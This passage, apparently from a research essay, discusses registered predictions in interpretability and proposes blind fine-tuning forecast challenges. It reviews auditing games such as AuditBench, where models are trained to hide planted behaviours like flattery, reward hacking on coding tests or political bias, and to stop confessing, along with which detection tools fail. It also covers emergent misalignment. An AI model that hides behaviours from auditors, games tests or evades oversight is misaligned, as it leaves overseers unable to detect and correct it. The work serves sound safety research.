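Another trick is to register many predictions and mention only the successes. Ten yes-or-no outcomes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so anyone who registers 1,024 files with a different combination in each is certain to have one perfect forecast. Readers therefore need to see every registered prediction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, reports every registered prediction that failed, but the researchers are withholding ten of the files they froze in advance. Some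 predictions are also too safe to be worth registering, such as the almost certain one that a model trained on bad medical advice will give bad medical advice.

### Registered predictions about what models learn

One researcher's small 2026 study tested the theory that a model's activations contain a piece of information if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. The theory had fitted several earlier results, including some on music and board games, but a prediction registered from it failed. The researcher committed the prediction to a public repository before training a model on paths through mazes. The next step in a maze depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on where the path started, so the accuracy of a probe (a small classifier that reads information from activations) at identifying the starting cell should be at most 0.10 higher for the trained model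 than for an untrained one. The measured gap was 0.15.

The researcher then weakened the theory to allow for attention heads that copy parts of the input forward whether or not the model needs them. The second registered test used web server logs. The revised theory predicted that the model would keep the size of the first request, which it could copy, but not a running count of large responses, which it would have to compute and didn't need. The prediction about the first request was correct. The result for the count was predicted to be within 0.10 of the untrained model's, but it was 0.29 higher, or 0.22 higher after a correction that could have reconciled it with the theory.

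Both registered tests went against the theory, although one part of the second succeeded. The threshold mattered in the maze test because the probe found the starting cell only 20% of the time, which would have been easy to call "mostly absent" without a number on record. The largest model in the study had 13 million parameters, so the results are little evidence about GPT-4o. But interpretability would need to get this kind of claim right, one made before training about what the training will put into a model.

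Researchers can mark their own predictions generously even when they have registered a range. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which are directions that get a model to carry out a task such as giving an antonym. The researchers registered a range for the average score on each of 12 tasks, and all 12 results were above their range. They marked six predictions as falsified and the other six as partly confirmed. One of the partly confirmed predictions had a range of 0 to 0.05 and a result of 0.112.

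*Not One Belief* (2026) registered the prediction that, after a user had tried to mislead a model, a probe of its activations would indicate whether its answer was correct better than a simpler measure, the model's stated confidence. The probe did better by 0.06, but the margin of error included zero. A second registered prediction was that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but confidence fell.

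*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a study of unanswerable questions, also reports two wrong expectations about fine-tuning: that a stage of preference training would make the model's output worse, and that removing overlapping training data would make a model generalize less to one subject. These few studies aren't a random sample of the field, but their predictions fit the results much less often than the post hoc explanations, which nearly always do.

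### The contest to predict replications

The Center for Open Science (COS) ran a three-round public challenge starting in 2025. Teams built automated methods to estimate the probability that each published research claim in a set would replicate when other researchers repeated the study on new data. COS compared the methods' Brier scores with 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. This was a fair baseline because about half of the claims replicated in every round.

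| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 46% | 32 points |

The last column gives the difference in replication rate between the claims that the teams rated most and least likely to replicate. In the third round, the methods still distinguished claims that replicated from those that did not, but their probabilities were too high. COS suggests that teams had become used to the replication rates of the earlier rounds. The third set of claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour, and 41 claims are too few to be sure of the reason.

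These results slightly overstate how well the teams could predict, because COS represents each team by its best-scoring model, and nobody could have known beforehand which model that would be. A single round would also have been misleading, since one might have concluded from the first that nobody could predict replications and from the second that everybody could.

### Protein structures

The best-known blind challenge is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. Teams use a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the three-dimensional shape it folds into, which is slow to determine by experiment. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they haven't yet released, the organisers publish only the sequences, and teams submit their predicted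 shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made each prediction.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 research groups made more than 128,000 submissions in the 2024 round of CASP, and that assessors scored them on 101 targets. The organisers have closed most of the obvious loopholes. CASP limits a team to five structural models per target in most cases and asks the laboratories to block public access to any information about the structure. Assessors can't compete in the categories they judge. CASP (2026) warns entrants that a team gets no recognition if it doesn't describe its method.

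The scoring isn't completely fixed, since assessors may add measures they consider appropriate. But they also apply the previous round's criteria where possible, which limits how much the scoring can change.

Blind prediction rounds have supported some claims about deep learning and weakened others. In 2020, AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. In 2024, despite similar claims for RNA, deep learning methods predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods, and both did very badly on molecules without a known relative. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also report that AlphaFold3, which they ran as a control, comfortably beat every team at placing small drug-like molecules on proteins, so without it the winning team would have looked like the state of the art.

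A challenge can also direct effort to a neglected problem. The organisers made complexes of antibodies and their targets a separate category in 2026 because existing methods usually failed on them. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in this category. But the ranking only compares teams, so the winning structures may still be inaccurate.

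### Prediction evaluations for developers

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a blog post for the AI governance organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposes testing model developers in a similar way. A regulator receives a model and the developer's own tests of it, then writes new tests of the same general kind. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer, who has to predict the results in a monitored setting without running the tests. Predictions little better than guessing would suggest that the developer doesn't understand how the model generalizes, and the regulator could ask for more testing or block the release.

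Chan also suggests that developers should at least predict better than a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. He is unsure whether the exercise is worthwhile, because a developer who doubts the existing tests could run more of them. That objection is weaker for fine-tuning data, where a good forecast would let the developer skip training the model. Chan's proposal covers models that have already been trained, so it would need some changes to work for forecasts made before fine-tuning.

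Nobody appears to have run a registered challenge on the effects of fine-tuning. AlignmentForecastBench comes closest, but Chen and colleagues used held-out cases, with no public deadline or outside teams. Many forecasters could enter such a challenge without looking inside the model. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five language models predict how 288 proposed changes to machine learning code would affect its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.49), though it underestimated large effects. These were effects on the task the code was written for, which are presumably easier to predict than side effects.

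### A protocol for fine-tuning

A first challenge could use two open models of about 14 billion parameters and 24 datasets that nobody has published or trained on. Twelve of the datasets would each contain a narrow flaw. The other 12 would be harmless look-alikes, for instance ones with the same flawed replies but where users openly ask for them, as in the educational control for insecure code.

Protein researchers can't determine a structure in the time between the release of a sequence and the deadline. A fine-tuning team could train the model overnight and report what happened. The datasets would therefore have to stay on the organiser's computers, where teams could read them and run their tools, with a limit on computing that rules out training. The challenge would then go as follows:

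1. The organiser publishes the training recipe, the scoring code and the thresholds, along with a hash of the test questions, which stay secret.
2. For each dataset, every team names up to five behaviours that it expects, with a definition and ten test prompts for each.
3. The organiser releases a list of 16 behaviours, some of them decoys, and the teams give a probability for each. At this point they have seen only the data and the starting model's ordinary answers.
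4. A random half of the teams get access to the starting model's activations. All teams get the same extra time and submit a second set of probabilities.
5. The organiser trains five copies of each model on each dataset, with different random seeds, and runs the scoring code.

The naming stage has to close before the list appears, because the list would reveal the answers. CASP similarly withholds the number of subunits in a protein complex at first and supplies it later. The fourth step assigns teams at random because people who build interpretability tools may also be unusually good at reading data. If the teams with access improve more between their two forecasts than the others do, the activations probably helped.

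Teams would post a hash of each file in a public registry before the deadline and reveal the file afterwards, so rivals couldn't copy it and nobody could alter it. They would need to add a random string to the file before hashing it, or rivals could guess its contents. A file with only a yes or no for each of 24 datasets has about 17 million possible versions, and a rival could quickly hash them all to find the match. Each team would get one scored entry per stage, and a registered file that it never revealed would receive the worst possible score.

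The organiser should also enter some simple baselines, including a constant forecast, a language model that reads the data, and a much smaller model trained on the same data. Some runs will be unusable, for example because the trained model writes gibberish. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) sensibly records registered predictions that fail a validity check in a separate category and never counts them as successes or failures. It also leaves models trained with three further random seeds unexamined for use in later predictions, and the organiser could do the same.

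Twenty-four datasets can support only a coarse conclusion. If access to activations made no difference and the datasets were independent, teams with access would still do better than the others on 17 or more datasets about 3% of the time, and on 16 or more about 8% of the time.

### A sample entry

A hypothetical dataset contains 5,000 replies about household budgets that leave out the fees on a loan without saying so. A look-alike dataset has the same replies, but each user has asked for a budget with a hidden mistake to set as a class exercise. A behaviour counts as having emerged in a run if its rate on 100 hidden questions is at least five percentage points higher than in the starting model. The forecasts and outcomes in this table are invented.

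| Dataset and behaviour | First forecast | With activations | Runs in which it emerged | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: harmful medical advice | 0.40 | 0.70 | 4 of 5 | 0.320 | 0.170 |
| Flawed: wants AI to rule people | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2 of 5 | 0.363 | 0.250 |
| Look-alike: harmful medical advice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| Look-alike: wants AI to rule people | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 of 5 | 0.003 | 0.040 |
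| Average | | | | 0.181 | 0.178 |

Each score is the Brier score over the five runs. For the first forecast in the first row, that is

(4 × (1 − 0.40)² + 1 × 0.40²) / 5 = 0.320

The activations seem to have helped a great deal on the flawed dataset, where the average score improved from 0.341 to 0.210. But the team also raised its forecasts for the look-alike, which cancelled almost all of that gain. Its tool may have detected the faulty budgets but not the users' requests for them. If the challenge had included only flawed datasets, the tool would have looked excellent.

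The Brier score penalises a false alarm and a missed danger equally, although a missed danger usually does more harm. Chan considers penalising underestimates more heavily, but notes that this would encourage developers to exaggerate.

The behaviours that the team named need a different score, because a vague name is likely to come true. The organiser would run the team's ten prompts on the trained models, and a behaviour that emerged would earn

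1 − (share of the 12 harmless datasets on which it also emerged)

If the team predicted "gives some wrong answers", the prediction would earn 0.25 points if the behavior also emerged after training on 9 of the 12 harmless datasets. "Recommends crimes to people who are short of money" would earn a full point if it emerged only after training on flawed data.

### Objections

Writing 24 original datasets and checking the judge's verdicts by hand would take much longer than training the models. Training five copies of two models on each dataset makes 240 runs, which would take a single processor a week at 42 minutes per run, the time one small dataset took in the experiment on the love of pandas. The datasets also lose most of their value once the results are public, so each round needs new ones. CASP avoids this extra work because laboratories were going to determine the structures anyway. Companies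 that fine-tune models for their own purposes could supply cases in the same way, if they were willing to share the data.

Outsiders can't read the activations of the strongest models, but a company could still register its own forecasts. Its interpretability team could post a hash of each prediction before a training run, which would commit the team to the prediction without revealing anything about the model. The company might later decline to publish an embarrassing prediction, but the hash would stay on the registry, so everyone could see that a prediction had been withheld. Someone independent would also have to run the tests that check the predictions.

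Registration only has to apply to claims of prediction, so it need not stifle exploratory work, as some researchers worry it would. Emergent misalignment was itself discovered through exploratory work. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) labels every claim as confirmatory, secondary, post hoc or exploratory, so readers can tell which ones the researchers committed to in advance. After its registered predictions failed, *Not One Belief* reported mostly exploratory measurements and labelled them as exploratory.

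The paperwork is a burden, though. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where a robot-like agent should store its experience, registered its hypotheses before any fine-tuning and had made sixteen amendments by the end, including one to correct a unit of measurement. *IatroBench* (2026) filed its plan with an outside registry, then added a system prompt that the plan had ruled out and skipped one of the planned checks. Both studies disclose these changes. In a prediction challenge, the organiser would handle most of the paperwork, and each team would only have to fill in a form.

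The hardest problem is a behaviour that neither the organiser nor any team has listed. The scoring code would miss it because nobody would have written prompts to test for it. The organiser could ask testers who have seen neither the data nor the forecasts to talk to each trained model and note anything that seems odd. Separate judges, who don't know which team wrote what, could then compare those notes with the teams' lists. If the testers found something that no team had named, that failure would be worth publishing. If the testers missed it too, the challenge would wrongly record the dataset as harmless.

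## Auditing games as blind tests

Researchers have already tested interpretability tools blind, though on finding hidden behaviours rather than forecasting them. In an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour into a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first team can check the second team's guesses, and the second team can't keep adjusting its tools to get the right result. Researchers call a model made for this purpose a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for study.

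A tool gets credit only for the improvement it brings:

uplift = (success rate with the tool) − (success rate without it)

Investigators can often find a planted behaviour just by chatting with the model. If they succeed 60% of the time with a sparse autoencoder and 60% without it, the autoencoder did not help them, however convincing its features look.

### From human teams to software agents

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first such game in 2025. They had trained a model to please its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successful teams inspected the features of a sparse autoencoder. With only four teams and several techniques in the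 game, it is hard to say how much any one technique helped. In another 2025 game, investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed in tests.

Human teams are hard to recruit, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with software agents, which can investigate the same model any number of times without remembering earlier attempts.

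### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, has 56 models for such agents to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on chat transcripts that show it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

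Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the models to imitate answers that didn't confess. The other, KTO, also used confessions as examples to avoid, and it worked better. The researchers taught each of 14 behaviours in two ways and suppressed confessions in two ways, which produced 56 models.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the model under test has a planted behaviour, but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any guess is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the agent in 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 with an extra tool. In each configuration, they ran it 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs.

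With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't read activations, raised this to 58.0%. A second language model writes up to 100 varied openings, and the audited model continues them as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2%, by making the model write the user's messages, and 51.6%, by forcing the first words of its answers. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, all three methods did about as well as chat alone.

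Five of the tools work on the model's internals. Two steer the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. The third is a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into the words they favour. The last is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Honesty steering was harmful, with a success rate of 22.3%. The average effect of the five depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

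| Behaviour taught with | Confessions suppressed with | Average change from the five internal tools | Models used to develop the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points | 6 of 14 |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 point | 6 of 14 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | None |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points | None |

The last column covers 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues set aside for developing the tools. They used these models to choose settings such as how strongly to steer and which of the autoencoder's features to discard as noise. They knew each model's behaviour and judged each setting by how much its output revealed about that behaviour. The tests on these models were therefore only partly blind, because the agent didn't know the behaviour but its tools had been tuned by people who did.

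The published counts for each behaviour include the 12 development models. The internal tools helped only in a group that contained development models, and did harm in the two groups that contained none. KTO training could explain this pattern even if tuning had no effect, and the transcript models trained with SFT did not benefit although six of them were development models. But these averages can't separate the two explanations. An average over the other 44 models would be a cleaner test.

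The paper's main example of sparse autoencoders helping also comes from a development model, trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that need no access to activations.

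### Evidence that the agent does not use

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

The simplest problem is that the agent doesn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could force the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

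A tool can also distract or mislead an agent. In one configuration, the agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri, the automated auditing tool, had already held with the model. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The summaries helped the agent identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising its successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But for a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Honesty steering misled agents because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

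The third explanation is that agents struggle to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue for someone who already knows the answer. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The difficulty is again in naming the behaviour, even though here it already exists and the agent can test as many ideas as its budget allows.

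Checking a hypothesis is easier. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a method for an auditor who already suspects something. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a small random fraction of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly from less training. For each fraction p, they compute

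R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run, but Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for these false claims. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search for revealing prompts had failed to find. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

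The gap may also shrink as tools improve. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new version of honesty steering, which works on activations, on the two groups of AuditBench models taught with documents. The agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool. The best tool in the original study scored 87% and 83% on the same two groups without access to activations, so the new tool performs about as well. The new result doesn't cover the models taught with transcripts, which were harder to audit.

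### How much the investigator already knows

Unlike somebody investigating an ordinary model, an AuditBench agent knows that there is something to find. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates can't show how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. The agent also gets ten guesses, which is generous when several of the behaviours are well-known faults such as flattery.

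*Distill to Detect* (2026) used the same investigator under a stricter rule. The final report had to name the exact preference, such as one for owls or Fanta, and saying only that the model seemed biased counted as a failure. But the agent had the information that the target was a preference of some kind, which rules out many other behaviours.

A short description of a behaviour can affect an audit. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking in coding tasks. When they let the auditing model read about the target's performance on a related benchmark, the average reward-hacking score rose for every pair of models they tried, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this effect. Tests of a tool's uplift should therefore give both groups of auditors the same background information,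 because otherwise an improvement that came from the instructions could be attributed to the tool.

Agents also earn credit only for finding the behaviour that the first team meant to plant. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their own investigation transcripts, they found that some models, nearly all of them trained with KTO, continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's next message. This happened because about 11% of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An agent that had reported this fault in the original game would have received no credit, although the fault was an unintended effect of fine-tuning.

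### How the training method affects the result

Planted behaviours may be easier to read from activations than behaviours that arise in other ways. In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same behaviours with different training methods. They trained 61 models from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. Some state false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Others favour Italian food, and the rest bring up submarines when discussing military matters.

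They used seven training methods. Six start from a finished chat model and train it further on transcripts, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which the researchers consider more realistic, repeats an earlier stage of the model's original training with altered data. The altered examples make up less than 2.5% of the preference data, so the model learns the behaviour alongside everything else it learns at that stage.

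A behaviour that shows up more often might be easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until every version of a model showed its behaviour about equally often. For the OLMo models, the rate was roughly 30% for the false baking facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines when the subject came up. Nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the one trained by the realistic method. The researchers also checked that an investigator who saw only ordinary answers on unrelated subjects could rarely guess the behaviour, and excluded a group of submarine models that failed this check.

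They then tested four tools, two of them blind. For activation oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the behaviour read the tool's output and proposed a hypothesis, and a separate judge graded it. For the logit lens and a variant called the Jacobian lens, there was no investigator, and the score was the total probability they gave to words already known to be relevant. A high score means that words like "submarine" appear prominently in the output, but an auditor might still have overlooked them among the other words.

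How well the tools worked varied widely between training methods, even though the behaviours were equally strong. The realistic method gave the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering in essentially every comparison. Otherwise, the ranking of methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the starting model. Adding unrelated data lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although one might expect it to hide a behaviour.

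The largest change came from distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 models this way, using teachers and students of different types so that subliminal learning could not interfere. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in their students. For students of models trained on pairs of answers, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that the tools pick up. A student learns only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it wouldn't inherit that trace.

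These results come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours, and the researchers could run some tests on only part of the collection. They are still a strong reason not to trust a tool just because it succeeded on one kind of model organism. This criticism matters less for the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. Training a finished model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code is the sort of narrow training that seems to leave readable traces, so the artificial case and the real one are much alike. A tool that works on such a model may still fail on a fault that arose gradually during a company's main training.

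### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studies odd behaviours that nobody planted. Its method, CHIVE, looks for these behaviours and then edits the prompt to find what causes them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with the function randomNum(max, min), and it gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The misleading parameter names were the cause, because the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers' agent renamed them a and b.

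Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into prediction questions. Each question describes a behaviour, its usual frequency and an edit to the prompt, and claims that the edit would change the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. This gap is sensible because each frequency comes from only 30 answers. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference between two such frequencies has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought each of those edits promising enough to try.

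The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and gives a probability that the claim is true. In the comparison, it can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes each activation in ordinary words. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

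| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, with more or fewer tool calls, and after another language model had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

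The tools did influence the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 10% to 16% of claims, mostly towards "no effect". This lowered the predictor's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81%. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal relationship for only three.

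Karvonen and colleagues think such tools do better in auditing games because narrow fine-tuning leaves an anomaly. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, a tool may show that the word is active in an unrelated conversation. But when a model misreads a function because of its parameter names, nothing in the activations looks out of place, since the names are in the prompt.

The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. Predictors could read the activations but not steer or edit them, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. This restriction excluded tools that might have helped. Nobody knows the best achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The task is also only a stand-in for real uses, because anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and observe the effect.

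Some people argue that interpretability is better at suggesting hypotheses than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a model's odd behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. The team described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case. The older models were blind to the causes, but the people who wrote the descriptions knew them and may have unintentionally included helpful details. The sample of four cases is also very small. Still, the test is a useful check on any claim that a tool produced an idea nobody would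 otherwise have had.

### What a win would show

A win in an auditing game is evidence of detection, the third of the four kinds of claim set out at the start, but only weak evidence that the same tool could have foreseen the behaviour.

Some of the best tools in these games would be useless to a forecaster because they recover part of the training data, which a forecaster already has. Text completion probably worked so well on models trained on invented documents because such models tend to write similar documents when they continue raw text. When a model that praises Anthropic researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behavior.

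Comparing the trained model with the original also helps a good deal. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles and the logit lens generally did better when they were given the difference between the two. This comparison is impossible before training, when only the original model exists.

The planted behaviours are also unsuitable for testing foresight, because AuditBench's transcripts show them and its documents describe them. Anyone who read the flattering model's training data would predict flattery. Emergent misalignment surprised people because the insecure code contained no praise of dictators and no advice about hitmen.

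The CHIVE task is closer in form to a forecast, because the predictor has to say what a change will do before seeing the result. But the change is to a prompt, so a tool that fails at this task might still give useful information about training. I don't expect forecasting the effects of training to be easy, though, because it also requires a causal claim that these data will produce that behaviour, and the tools almost never supplied causal claims even about a single conversation.

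### Turning the game into a forecast

To test forecasting, the organiser would give auditors the training data and the starting model but withhold the trained model. The first team can't plant a surprising side effect on demand, so it would instead have to choose a dataset, train the model on it and find out what happened.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) comes closest to this design. An auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads a complete dataset and lists up to four behaviours that fine-tuning on it would cause (AuditBench allows ten guesses), or answers that nothing notable would change. A judge compares the list with the fine-tuned model's answers and gives each guess 1 point for a strong match, 0.5 for a partial one, 0.2 for a weak one and 0 for none.

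In a second version, three other language models each choose from eight behaviours, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. This version is easier in one respect, because the auditors know that one of the eight became more common. They can't answer "none of the above", since auditors chose that option too often in an early experiment. Neither version gives the auditor the starting model's activations, so both measure how well a language model can forecast from the data alone, which is the baseline an interpretability tool would have to beat.

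The agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) can read the fine-tuning data, question the models and run benchmarks before it gives a risk score from 0 to 10. A high score could therefore reflect either a prediction or misbehavior the agent observed in the trained model. Removing access to the trained model would show whether the agent can predict misbehavior without observing it.

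A fuller version of the game could assign auditors at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Starting model | Internal tools | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Chat only | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference between groups 2 and 3 measures how much the tools improve forecasting. Group 4 plays the ordinary auditing game, which shows whether the behaviour can be found at all. The datasets would need to include harmless look-alikes, as in the challenge protocol described earlier. The first three groups would not be allowed to train models, which rules out the method of Kane and colleagues because it relies on fine-tuning.

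The tool-to-agent gap would be a problem here too. If group 3 did no better than group 2, the activations might contain nothing useful, or the agents might have ignored what was there. The organiser could check afterwards by showing the tools' output to a judge who knows the outcome and asking whether it contained a clear clue. The judge would have the benefit of hindsight, so the answer could help improve the tool but shouldn't count towards its score.

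Suppose group 4 names the behaviour for 60% of the datasets, while groups 2 and 3 each name it for 20%. In that case, the tools did not improve the forecasts, even if a further comparison shows that they helped group 4 a great deal.

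## Would the tools have predicted emergent misalignment in early 2025?

All of these tests came after the discovery, so they can't settle what somebody with interpretability tools would have concluded about the insecure-code dataset in January 2025. Anyone who thinks the tools would have predicted the result needs an argument like this one:

1. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o already represented a broadly misaligned character.
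2. An analyst could have extracted that representation without first training a misaligned model.
3. Insecure code pushes a model towards that character measurably more than secure code does, and more than insecure code that a user requested for teaching.
4. An analyst would have thought to check for that character in a coding dataset.
5. A threshold fixed beforehand would have raised the alarm on insecure code without flagging too many harmless datasets.

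Premises 1 to 3 show only that a prediction was possible, so the argument also needs premises 4 and 5 to show that somebody would have made it. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Tools and access in January 2025

Most of the techniques were public by early 2025. Wang and colleagues build on sparse autoencoder research from 2023 and 2024 and on a 2024 method for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues published the refusal direction in 2024. Persona vectors, now a common way to turn a named trait into a direction, came in July 2025, but their basic step of subtracting one average activation from another was not new.

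Access was a bigger obstacle. OpenAI had not released GPT-4o's weights, so only its own staff could read the activations. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers query the trained model but not see its activations. OpenAI's staff would also have needed a suitable autoencoder. The one in the persona study took 136 billion tokens of text to train, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI had it ready in January 2025.

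Outsiders could have studied an open model and hoped that GPT-4o would respond to the data in the same way, but this would have been unreliable for insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the only open models that became misaligned with both random seeds were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both came out after the discovery of emergent misalignment. Llama-3.1-70B was available in time, but it became misaligned with only one of the two seeds. Other groups have found the effect in smaller models, usually at low rates. An accurate forecast for most open models of the time might have been that training on insecure code would cause little misalignment.

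### A misaligned character in the starting model

Some of the evidence for premise 1 doesn't depend on hindsight. Researchers knew by 2023 that chat models could play malicious characters, because they had described persona jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues later found features for such characters using an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model. They already knew about emergent misalignment when they looked, but that can't have created the features. They also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, the ordinary one and one that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. The two became about equally misaligned, which suggests that the character doesn't come from damage to safety training.

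It is less certain that there is only one such character. Steering with different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour, and the vectors fitted to individual pieces of malicious code were not very similar to one another. An analyst might have found several bad characters without knowing which one mattered.

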